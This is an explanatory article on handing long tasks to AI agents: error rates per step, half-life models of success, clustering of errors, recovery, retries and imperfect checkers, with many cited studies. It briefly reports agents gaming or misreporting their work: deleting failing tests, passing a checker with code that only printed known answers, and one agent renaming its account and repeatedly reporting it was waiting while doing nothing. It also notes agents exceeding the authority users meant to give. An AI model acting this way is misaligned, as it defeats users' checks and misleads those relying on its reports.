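# Long unattended runs and delegation: how error correction and iteration change what can be handed to AI agents

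## What does it mean to leave an agent working for hours?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal, seeing the result of each action before it chooses the next. The tools are ordinary software, such as commands that open a file, run a program, search the web or send an email. An agent can therefore carry out a task itself, while a chatbot gives advice for a person to act on. People now leave agents to work for hours, mostly on programming. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sampled nearly a million actions by its customers' agents for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), and almost half were software engineering.

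### One job, step by step

Suppose a small company sells concert tickets online, and the part of its program that calculates refunds has broken. The company asks an agent to "Fix the failing tests", a request Anthropic uses as the worked example in its guide to the agent loop. A test is a small program that runs the main one on a known case and compares its answer with the right one.

A developer types the request and goes to lunch. The agent runs all forty tests. Three fail, and the error messages point to a file. The agent opens the file and finds a line that sets the refund to zero whenever a ticket has no booking fee. It rewrites the line and runs the tests again. Two of the three now pass, but the third still fails, and a test that passed before now fails because the monthly accounts relied on the old zero. The agent reads the accounts code, replaces its first change with a different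 one, and runs the tests a third time. All forty pass. It writes the developer a short summary and stops.

Each action, together with the result that comes back, is a *step*, and the refund job took seven. Anthropic's guide uses "turn" for one pass through the loop. In the guide, a question about which files are in a folder might take two or three turns, while reworking a login system and its tests can take dozens of tool calls. Anthropic's usage study, however, uses "turn" for the whole stretch from when the agent starts to when it stops.

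Nobody could have written out the seven steps beforehand, because the sixth was needed only after the third went wrong. The main distinction in Anthropic's *Building effective agents* is between "workflows", in which programmers fix the order of operations in advance, and agents, in which the model directs its own process. The paper argues that to do this, an agent needs "ground truth" from its environment at each step, such as the output of code it has just run. *Designing agentic loops*, by the programmer Willison (2025), suggests thinking of coding agents as "brute force tools". That is a fair description of what happened to the refund code, where the first fix was wrong, the tests exposed it, and a second attempt took very little extra work.

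A language model by itself only produces text. When it writes a request to run tests, other software, called the *harness*, has to run them and return the output. The harness also manages the agent's memory and decides when it continues, restarts or stops, for example after a maximum number of steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus its harness. Both parts matter when explaining failures. In 26 of 58 failed runs from one public collection, the model provider's content filter cut the run short, and the harness then returned a final answer that no model had written.

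Every time the harness calls the model, it passes along a record of the job so far. The model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called the *context window*. Seven steps and two files fit easily, but a day's work may not. The software engineer Osmani (2026) points out in *Long-running Agents* that even a window of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) fills up, and that models get worse well before it does. An agent that has lost track of its earlier work may bring back a bug it fixed nine turns ago. Keeping notes outside the window is one of the main jobs of harness design.

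The forty tests are a *checker*, meaning anything that judges the work independently of the agent's own belief about it. A proof checker, a second model or a person can also do this. Checkers matter because the agent has to decide when to stop. According to Anthropic's advice to users of Claude Code, its programming agent, Claude stops when the work looks done, and it has no other signal unless it can run a check. Without tests, the refund agent would probably have stopped after its first edit, which looked reasonable but broke the accounts. When the checker is a second model, Anthropic recommends starting it with an empty context window, so that the assumptions behind the code don't influence its judgment.

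A checker covers only the cases its makers thought of. If nobody wrote a test for refunds in foreign currencies, forty passes are no evidence that those refunds work.

### Ten hours, one hour or six minutes

Suppose the agent now has a bigger job, moving the ticket shop from one payment company to another. The job would take a skilled programmer ten hours and the agent one hour of running time, but the agent stops every six minutes to ask a question or get permission. The developer who went to lunch comes back to an agent that has been waiting since minute six. Ten hours, one hour and six minutes are all correct answers to the question of how long this agent can work, though each is ten times the next.

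The ten hours are how long the task takes a skilled person, which is the unit used in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a research organization that tests what AI models can do, pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to attempt most of the tasks in its collection, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In Filan's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, gave examples of tasks of different lengths. Picking out which of a few files probably contains a password takes a person seconds. Writing a script of 20 or 30 lines to process a small table of data takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural network after someone has scrambled its embeddings, the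 lists of numbers with which it represents words, takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours.

The parts of a long task, in this sense, have to depend on one another. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split them up. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. The human times also come from people new to the project, much like a freelancer in the first week. Someone who knew the ticket shop's code well might need far less than ten hours.

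A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, based on how long they take humans. People often mistake it for the time an agent can spend working alone, and METR has had to correct them more than once. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up, so an agent may need only an hour or two to complete an eight-hour task.

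The time a run takes by the clock is, by itself, poor evidence of how much work the agent did. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its last 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. After 98 actions and 22 minutes, it had copied nothing and its account still had the wrong name. Repeated errors can also lengthen a run. The same researchers note that a task that needs twenty operations may take eighty if the agent keeps having to redo them.

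Long runs can be productive. Osmani cites an Anthropic announcement of more than 30 hours of autonomous coding in internal tests, including a run that produced a chat application of 11,000 lines. But someone has to look at the application to know that the run was productive, because an agent that spent 30 hours waiting for Alex Turner would have run for just as long.

The six minutes were an *unattended run*, a stretch of agent work with no human input between its start and end. The length of a run determines whether the developer can go to lunch, and it depends on the person and the settings as well as the model. In early 2026 the median run in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, while METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models behind it, at nearly five hours. Anthropic cautions against comparing the two figures directly. METR's figure comes from tests in which the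 model has nobody to consult and nothing real is at stake. The Claude Code figure comes from daily use, in which Claude pauses to ask for feedback and people interrupt it.

### Handing over the decisions

*Delegation* means handing over a goal together with the decisions needed to reach it. By asking for "Fix the failing tests", the developer at lunch has left the agent to decide which file to change and whether the accounts code is off limits. The instruction doesn't even rule out deleting the three failing tests, a failure Osmani calls very common.

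In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues regard this handover of discretion as unavoidable. People give instructions in loose everyday language, so the agent has to interpret the request, choose the actions and decide what to report afterwards. An agent can therefore complete a task in a way its user would have forbidden. The paper cites research by Pochampally and others, who found that users often regretted delegating when the agent exceeded the authority they had meant to give it, even when the final result counted as a success.

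*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) uses a stricter definition of delegation, which involves transferring responsibility and accountability as well as authority. This definition fits a contractor better than a present-day agent. If the repaired code pays every customer twice, the ticket company cannot recover the money from the agent. The company bears the consequences of the agent's decisions, so it has a reason to check the work.

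In the opposite arrangement, a person approves each action. Claude Code worked this way by default in early 2026, proposing each command or edit and waiting for approval. On the refund job, the developer would have reviewed seven proposals. To reject the third, the plausible edit that broke the accounts, the developer would have needed to know how the accounts used the refund figure, and learning that is a good part of the work. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a looser arrangement. A user asks for a "like" button, and the agent writes it, runs the tests and returns a version that appears to work. The user then checks the result by hand and writes the next instruction.

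Many arrangements fall in between. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish monitoring that is continuous, periodic or triggered by particular events, and they want tighter control over irreversible actions, such as a financial trade or an email to an outsider. A sensible developer might let the agent edit code freely but require approval for any refund to a real customer. The approvals would occasionally interrupt the work, but they would guard against mistakes that another round of testing could not fix.

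### Who catches the errors

Suppose a job would take a developer four hours by hand. An agent can do it in two hours of running time, but it makes so many mistakes that the developer has to check it every five minutes, and each check takes three minutes while the agent waits. That makes 24 checks and 72 minutes of reading and correcting. The five-minute gaps are too short for much other work, so the job takes up three hours and twelve minutes of the developer's time and saves 48 minutes at best. A developer who has to correct the agent this often is still doing the job. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who said that babysitting the agent took several times longer than working alone would have.

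Now suppose the agent makes mistakes at the same rate but has good tests and fixes the mistakes they expose. The repairs lengthen its run to three hours, but the developer spends only ten minutes writing the request and thirty reviewing the result, which saves three hours and twenty minutes. Anthropic describes the change as "the difference between a session you watch and one you walk away from", and warns users in its guide that "you become the verification loop" if the agent has no check it can run.

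The thirty minutes at the end are the *review time*, the time people need to decide whether the delivered work is acceptable. The *oversight burden* is the review time plus the time people spend specifying, approving, watching and interrupting. This burden may not fall in proportion to the number of interruptions. METR (2026) expects that an agent needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. Reviewers can also catch only the problems they can see. When Mittal and colleagues questioned 73 experienced users of agents, the failures these users rated as most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

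The second calculation depends heavily on the tests, and programming is a favorable case. An agent that books travel or drafts a market forecast follows the same loop of reading, acting, seeing a result and revising, but no test can show today whether a forecast for next year is right. Tomašev and colleagues describe a scale of verifiability with mathematical proofs and formally verified code at one end, where automatic checks can stand in for trust. Open-ended research is near the other end and requires either a highly trusted delegate or expensive human oversight. Someone who delegates a forecast may therefore have to go back to checking every few minutes, or may skip the checks and leave the client to find the mistakes. How useful an agent's hours are to the person delegating depends on who catches the errors and how much of that person's own time it takes.

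## Why do small error rates make long tasks fail?

Suppose the agent moving the ticket shop to a new payment company has an *error rate per step* of 1%, meaning that each step has a 1% chance of introducing a mistake that matters to the outcome, and nobody corrects these mistakes. Sending refunds to the wrong account counts as a mistake here, but misspelling a comment in the code doesn't. At this rate, the agent would get all seven steps of the refund job right about 93% of the time. If the payment job takes 200 steps, the agent would finish it without a mistake only 13% of the time, and if it takes 500 steps, less than 1% of the time.

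### Multiplying the odds

If each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before it, two steps both succeed with probability p × p, and n steps with probability p^n. To find how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to some level s, set p^n equal to s and take logarithms of both sides:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, it has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, since ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) ≈ 69. At 99.9% per step, the length rises to 693 steps. The table gives rounded lengths for other cases.

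| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

An agent that makes one error per thousand steps can take on a 693-step job if its user accepts failure half the time, but only a 10-step job if the user accepts one failure in a hundred.

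For small error rates, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of success is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles that length. Raising accuracy per step from 90% to 91% removes a tenth of the errors and adds less than one step, while raising it from 98% to 99% removes half of the errors and adds about 35 steps.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that single-step tests can hide progress on long tasks. Suppose the task length an agent completes half the time keeps doubling, from 8 steps to 16, 32 and 64. The corresponding success rates per step are 91.7%, 95.8%, 97.9% and 98.9%. A single-step test would show gains shrinking from four percentage points to one, while the tasks that could be delegated became eight times as long.

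The same arithmetic can make long tasks look hopeless. Sinha and colleagues use assumptions similar to those in a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, each based on those before it.) This pessimism is reasonable if p stays at 99%, but if p keeps rising toward 1, the same formula predicts rapid growth in the length of tasks a model can complete.

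### A half-life for agents

Steps are an awkward unit for planning because nobody knows beforehand how many a job will need, and one agent may do in a single command what another does in ten. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), used time instead, following METR in measuring a task by how long it takes a skilled person. His model assumes that an agent that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of failing in every minute of task time. This chance is called the hazard rate, and if it is constant, the success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, as in radioactive decay. The agent's half-life is then its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

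An agent with a half-life of ten hours has a 50% chance of completing the ten-hour payment job. A 20-hour job requires it to get through ten hours twice, so its chance is 25%. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. This is why an agent with a time horizon of one day is less likely to complete two days' work, even if the second day only repeats the first, because it has to get both days right.

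An agent's horizon at success rate s, meaning the length of task it completes at that rate, is ln(s) / ln(0.5) times its half-life. An agent with a ten-hour half-life succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 3.2 hours, and 90% of the time on tasks that take an hour and a half. To succeed 99% of the time, it needs tasks that take a person less than nine minutes, and for 99.9%, less than one minute. METR had found by early 2025 that horizons were doubling every seven months. Ord calculated that, at that pace, agents' 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after their 50% horizon did.

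The half-life model, which assumes a constant hazard, comes close to the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested at the time. Claude's 50% horizon was 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes under the half-life model. The measured figure was 15 minutes, a small gap given how noisy the measurements are. The match is worse across models. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while the half-life model predicts that they should be about three times shorter. The tasks also came mostly from software, security and machine learning, and all were scored automatically. Ord said that nobody knew whether the pattern held elsewhere.

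The human results fit a constant hazard less well. People in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A 12-hour task is eight times as long, so a constant hazard would imply a success rate of about 0.4%, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better than AI agents at going back and correcting mistakes.

Ord also gives a more mundane explanation. If two equally large groups of programmers have half-lives of one hour and ten hours, together they succeed half the time on 2.6-hour tasks. A constant hazard would then predict 7% success on ten-hour tasks, but the true rate is 25%, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the better group. The pooled success rate falls more slowly than a constant hazard predicts, even though nobody in this example corrects errors. Mixing easy and hard tasks can have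 the same effect on a single agent's curve.

Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which has an extra parameter, k, that lets the hazard rise or fall. The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is lower. The analysis estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, an agent with a 50% chance on a ten-hour task has a 20% chance on a 40-hour one, where the half-life model predicts 6%. On short tasks it does far worse than the half-life model predicts, reaching 99% only on tasks of about half a minute. But METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon twenty times longer. Ord concluded that these high-reliability horizons are deeply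 uncertain.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) then showed that curves of success against task length cannot settle whether the hazard falls during a task. However precisely METR measures such a curve, the hazard could still be rising within every task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Running the same task more than once gives some of the missing information. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task, since both require working for two hours without failing. If the hazard falls, the second hour of a long task is safer than the first, so succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as hard as succeeding once at a task longer than two hours.

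In METR's records of repeated runs, Zhao found no model for which the equivalent task was clearly more than double the length. For the five leading models in the older of two data releases, it was clearly less than double, which is evidence against a falling hazard. This result depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as short and long tasks having an equal spread of difficulty. In the newer release, it disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that people were timed on. It may also mean that a task's difficulty for agents rises faster than the time it takes people. Still, a low k is now weak evidence that agents become less likely to fail as they go, and equally weak evidence that people's slower decline comes from better error correction. The half-life remains useful for rough estimates near the 50% horizon, but the nine-minute figure for 99% is unreliable.

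### A running sum

Making every step equally easy and counting the errors is a more direct way to test whether a model is as likely to get step 100 right as step 1. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to the running total and replied with the new total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the replies should be 88 and then 57. Any failure must come from carrying out the steps, because the model receives the words in order and has nothing to plan, and it needs no outside knowledge with the dictionary in its context window.

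The researchers tested four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and three Gemma3 models, with 4 to 27 billion. Each model did 100 runs and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family got the first total right almost every time. Yet even the best, the largest Qwen3, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model that is right 95.5% of the time on each turn has only an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, although they had no advantage in knowledge. The models stayed nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of them, but they made mistakes when they had to do both while keeping track of a total.

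Sinha and colleagues also tested whether the error rate itself changed during a run. They scored each turn on whether the model had added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake counted only once. Accuracy on this measure still fell as the runs went on.

Accuracy could have fallen because the growing conversation made the task harder or because the models were reacting to the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's past answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the past answers were correct, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length does some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further with each increase in the share of wrong answers. In what the researchers call *self-conditioning*, a model becomes more likely to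 err after seeing its own errors.

Making the models larger solved the problem of length but not the effect of earlier errors. Three models with over 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a larger Qwen3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they too got worse as the researchers added errors to it. The suggested explanation is that language models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a page of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum.

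Qwen3 models trained to write out their reasoning before answering had stable accuracy at turn 100, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their training used reinforcement learning, which rewards reaching the right answer and may have weakened their tendency to continue a pattern. The software also deleted their old reasoning after each turn, and the new reasoning the researchers read didn't refer back to earlier answers. The experiment doesn't show which of these mattered more. Gemma3 models that wrote out their steps still self-conditioned, so writing out steps was not enough on its own. Telling models to recheck the running total each turn had mixed results, partly because the checks filled the context window and contained errors of their own. Hiding all but the last few turns helped a good deal, but that works only when a task doesn't depend on anything older.

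Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in one reply. Given many words at once and not allowed to reason, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably get beyond about six additions. With reasoning, and required to be 80% accurate, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. These were leading models in 2025, yet they differed this widely on simple arithmetic.

An error can also do lasting damage without causing new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had the smaller Qwen3-8B keep a ledger for 400 steps, again without reasoning. Each line began with a counter one higher than the last, and the model never miscounted in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps in all. Serval then raised the counter by ten in one of the model's past lines. In all 20 runs, the model kept adding one correctly to the false number, so its count was still ten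 too high 20 steps later. When every message included a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps. An agent that records the wrong currency for the ticket shop's new payment account could likewise do hours of competent work based on that mistake.

### Errors that arrive together

Errors still cluster in real runs, even though moving a payment system is very different from adding numbers and agents now usually run on models that reason before they act. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) used human-checked labels that marked each step as right or wrong in 2,416 runs, some repairing software and others operating a computer through a terminal. In software work, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3%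 and 58.1%.

Much of this comes from earlier mistakes carrying forward, an effect Serval produced on purpose. Two AI judges, with moderate agreement, classified each mistake as new or as a consequence of an earlier one. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through, and in 74 runs the agents kept the false belief or bad plan and used it again. Because all 95 runs failed, we can't tell from them how often agents recover from an early error.

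The jump from 3.0% to 40.4% probably exaggerates how much one error causes the next. Some tasks are too hard for the agent throughout, so their runs are full of errors, and one wrong step is likely to follow another even if the two are unrelated. Correcting for this requires comparing steps within the same run, as Lee (2026) did in *Capable but Unreliable*. Lee studied 22 models attempting 108 tasks three times each, and focused on cases where a model both succeeded and failed at the same task. For each task, Lee listed the tools that most of the successful runs had used and treated a call to any other tool as off the usual path. One off-path call raised the chance of another immediately after it by 22.7 percentage points, against a baseline of 18.1%. The effect was somewhat stronger in failed runs than in successful ones.

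A call off the usual path may be a sensible alternative rather than an error, and a harmless detour can take several calls, so some clustering would occur even without errors. But successful and failed runs looked alike for the first half and clearly separated only toward the end, as we would expect if small departures were adding up. The tasks involved calendars, email, spreadsheets and online shops as well as code, so the tendency isn't confined to programming.

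Editing past errors out of an agent's record to prevent new ones would be safe in the running sum, where the errors existed only in the record. But an agent's mistakes usually also change something outside the conversation. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents that had just saved a wrong value, altered the record and let another model continue. When they left the error visible and added a note with the correct value, the second model got 66% of its next few targets right, compared with 51% after an uninformative note. When they rewrote the record so that the first agent seemed to have saved the correct value, the second model got 44% right, compared with 50% without the rewriting. The saved value was still wrong, and nothing in the record now indicated that it needed fixing. In real work, an error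 in the history can mislead an agent but can also be its best clue about what to fix.

### Independent errors and no repair

The formula p^n rests on two assumptions: that a step's chance of failing doesn't depend on earlier steps, and that no error is ever repaired. Both assumptions fail in practice.

Suppose that whether a step is correct depends only on whether the previous step was, with the rates that Rahman and colleagues measured for software work. Over a long run, about 4.8% of steps will be wrong. If those errors were independent, a run of 28 steps, about the average in their software tasks, would have a 25% chance of being free of errors. But errors cluster, and a correct step is followed by another correct step 97% of the time, so the chance is 0.97^28, or 43%. Clustering concentrates the same number of errors in fewer runs. If a single error always ruined a run, clustering would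 therefore let more runs succeed, because further errors in a ruined run would make no difference.

Clustering does harm when errors can be repaired, because the agent has to find and fix a mistake just when its next step is most likely to be wrong too. Even so, the agent solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which Rahman and colleagues could identify a first mistake. Under the formula, the refund job had already failed at its third step, the edit that broke the accounts, but the agent replaced that edit and finished the job.

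## How much further does an agent get if it can repair its errors?

After the refund agent made its bad edit and before it repaired it, the job contained an error but had not yet failed. The formula p^n leaves out this state. Wang and colleagues include it in a small mathematical model, which gives a first idea of how much repair helps. An agent can also discard a bad attempt and start over, or a harness can split the job into tiny pieces and put each one to a vote.

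### Clean, contaminated or failed

A run in this model is always clean, contaminated or failed. It starts clean. Each step of a clean run has a probability q, the error rate, of introducing an error that makes the run contaminated. Each step of a contaminated run has a probability r, the *recovery rate*, of repairing the error and making the run clean again, and a probability b of making it fail permanently. Wang and colleagues set q at 3% and b at 5%, purely as an illustration. If the first error were always fatal, an agent with a 3% error rate would have an even chance of lasting 23 steps.

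With repair, most errors stop mattering. A contaminated run eventually leaves that state one way or the other, and the chance that it leaves by failing is b/(b + r). At a recovery rate of 30%, that is 5 in 35, or one in seven. Errors arrive at a rate of q per step, so failures arrive at a rate of roughly

q × b / (b + r)

This comes to 0.43% per step, which gives a half-life of about 160 steps, seven times the original 23.

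The shortcut overstates the benefit of repair because it ignores the time a run spends contaminated. Without repair, an error takes 20 steps on average to become fatal, so even an agent that never fixes anything usually keeps running for a while after its first error. We can include that time by treating a run as a series of cycles, each with a clean spell followed by a contaminated one. On average, a clean spell lasts 1/q steps, a contaminated spell lasts 1/(b + r) steps, and a run goes through (b + r)/b cycles before it fails. Multiplying the average cycle length by the average number of cycles gives an average run length of (q + b + r)/(qb) steps. The last two columns of the table come from solving the model exactly.

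| Recovery rate per step | Average steps before failure | Half the runs have failed by about step | Chance of lasting 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53 | 44 | 1% |
| 10% | 120 | 85 | 18% |
| 30% | 253 | 176 | 45% |
| 60% | 453 | 314 | 64% |

Counted this way, a recovery rate of 30% makes runs four or five times as long. That is still enough to give a 200-step payment job, which would otherwise almost certainly fail, a close to even chance of lasting to the end. However, about 8% of the runs that last 200 steps contain an error the agent hasn't yet repaired, and the developer receives those too.

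Making fewer errors remains very valuable. For an agent that already recovers from 30% of its errors, halving the error rate would lengthen the average run as much as raising the recovery rate to 65%.

An agent that can repair its errors still has a half-life, only a longer one, because its chance of failure per step settles at a constant level after the first few steps. Ord suggests that people do relatively well on long tasks because they are better at correcting mistakes. A steady recovery rate would give people a longer half-life, but their success rate would still fall as fast as that half-life predicts. For it to fall more slowly, their recovery would have to improve as they went along, perhaps because they were learning the project.

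The model's weakest assumption is that all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose the agent never notices one in five of its errors and has a 30% chance per step of recovering from each of the rest. The average run then lasts 126 steps instead of 253, because every unnoticed error is certain to end in failure, while only one in seven of the others does.

Some errors also cause harm before the agent can repair them. If one in ten errors sends money to a stranger, the average run can't exceed 333 steps, however quickly the agent repairs the others. Trying to recover can also cause this kind of harm. In UndoBench, a test cited by Wang and colleagues, simply repeating an action after its confirmation was lost duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. In the ticket shop, that could mean paying a refund twice.

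The model also keeps r constant, although errors cluster in real runs, and it leaves out repairs that spoil good work. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) works out when a retry is worth making. Let R be the chance that a retry fixes a wrong answer and D the chance that it ruins a right one. If a fraction π of the answers flagged for a retry are wrong, retrying fixes an average of πR answers per flag and ruins (1 − π)D, so it helps only when π is above D/(R + D). If retries fix 10% of wrong answers and ruin 30% of right ones, three in four flagged answers must be wrong for retrying to break even.

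Hegde tried this on school mathematics problems with Llama 2 7B, which is weak by current standards and got 72% of them wrong. When the model retried a wrong answer, it fixed it only 12.3% of the time. At that rate, even if a perfect detector had directed all 540 retries to wrong answers, the model would have fixed only about 66 of its 1,319 answers. Stronger models should do better, but the inequality applies to them too, and an agent with good tests can still make its work worse if its repairs are bad enough.

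### Starting over

When an agent can't find its mistake, the harness can discard the attempt and start again. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For an agent that succeeds 30% of the time, that chance is 83% with five tries and 97% with ten. But the developer wants one working payment system, so something has to identify a successful attempt.

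Suppose the shop's tests are imperfect, and pass every correct fix but also 10% of the wrong ones. If 30 out of 100 attempts are right, all 30 pass, and so do 7 of the 70 wrong ones. That means 30 of the 37 accepted fixes, or about 81%, are right. Allowing more tries doesn't improve this figure, because every new attempt goes through the same tests.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact probability of ending up with a correct result:

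S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is the probability that a try is both correct and accepted (0.30 in the example), and s is the probability that the checker accepts it (0.37). After five tries, 73% of jobs end with a correct fix, 17% with a wrong one that passed, and 10% with nothing. With unlimited tries, every job ends with an accepted fix, but 19% of those fixes are wrong. Retrying therefore replaces some failures the developer can see with wrong fixes that the checker missed, which may leave the developer worse off.

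A weaker agent needs a more accurate checker. If an agent gets a task right only one time in twenty, the same tests would accept nearly two wrong fixes for every right one. For 95% of accepted fixes to be right, the tests could let through at most 2.3% of the first agent's wrong fixes and 0.3% of the second's. Retries make it possible to hand over tasks that an agent usually fails, but they shift the difficulty from doing the work to checking it.

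*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes an exception for checkers that never accept bad work, such as proof checkers in mathematics. If such a checker sometimes rejects good work, the only effect is that more tries are needed. Most software tests can accept bad work. Stroebl and colleagues had models of varying strength solve short programming problems many times, kept the solutions that passed the standard tests, and ran those against a much larger set of tests. Solutions from weaker models failed the larger set more often. Even with unlimited tries, several of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models.

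They also found that when shipping a hidden bug does harm, the best number of tries is often below ten, even if computing is free. This is because the jobs left in a batch are harder, on average, after each round of tries. Suppose half the jobs are easy, with a 60% chance of success per try, and half are hard, with a 2% chance, and the checker again passes 10% of wrong work. On the first try, 82% of accepted results are right. On the sixth, only 21% are, because the agent has already finished nearly all the easy jobs. A developer therefore has less reason to trust a fix that passed on the sixth try than one that passed on the first.

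The same mixture of easy and hard jobs makes the 83% figure too optimistic. Iyengar gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten tries would have produced a correct answer for 96% of them. The measured rate was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A different model, Gemma-7B, mostly failed on the same problems, so adding it would have helped less than one might hope.

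Adding more judges to a weak checker can make the answers it accepts less reliable. Suppose each judge accepts right answers 90% of the time. Suppose also that a third of wrong answers are plausible enough for each judge to accept them 80% of the time, and that no judge accepts the other two-thirds. A single judge then accepts 27% of the wrong answers, while a large panel deciding by majority accepts 33%, because the majority reliably accepts the plausible ones. The panel also accepts all the right answers, up from 90%, but that is a smaller proportional increase. If half the answers were right to begin with, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 77% to 75%.

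Real judges can behave like this. In one set of mathematics problems that Iyengar analyzed, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Those problems met the condition under which adding judges does harm, but a set of graduate-level science questions did not.

Ordinary test suites have holes too. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit that found 28 defects in the automatic checkers for a set of long programming tasks. Most of the defects made checkers reject good work. But the checker for a fluid-flow simulator gave full marks to 134 lines of code that simulated nothing and just evaluated the known answers printed in the task description. The strongest agents had written real simulations, so their scores would not have revealed the hole. The more times an agent retries in order to pass, the more likely it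 is to stumble into such a hole.

When the checker gives a grade, extra attempts seem to help mainly by reducing the harm from an unlucky run. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents built models to make predictions from data, and a fixed rule kept the best of several attempts. Scores ranged from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Making ten attempts instead of one raised the typical score by only 0.0136, and three attempts gave more than half of that gain. The worst results, at the fifth percentile, improved by 0.0240, about three times as much as the best results.

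All of this assumes that a failed attempt can be thrown away. An agent that makes five attempts to book a nonrefundable flight may leave the customer with five tickets. Programming is a favorable case in this respect also, because each attempt at a repair can run on its own copy of the code.

### A million moves without a mistake

Voting can catch errors without tests. It relies on independent answers being more likely to agree when they are right than when they are wrong. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves.

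They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Even an error rate of one in a thousand would have meant about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. To avoid them, the researchers split the task as finely as possible, with one move per call to the model. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy that solves the puzzle, the previous move and the current position, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The model saw no earlier history, so past mistakes couldn't make it more likely to err, as they did in the running sums of Sinha and colleagues.

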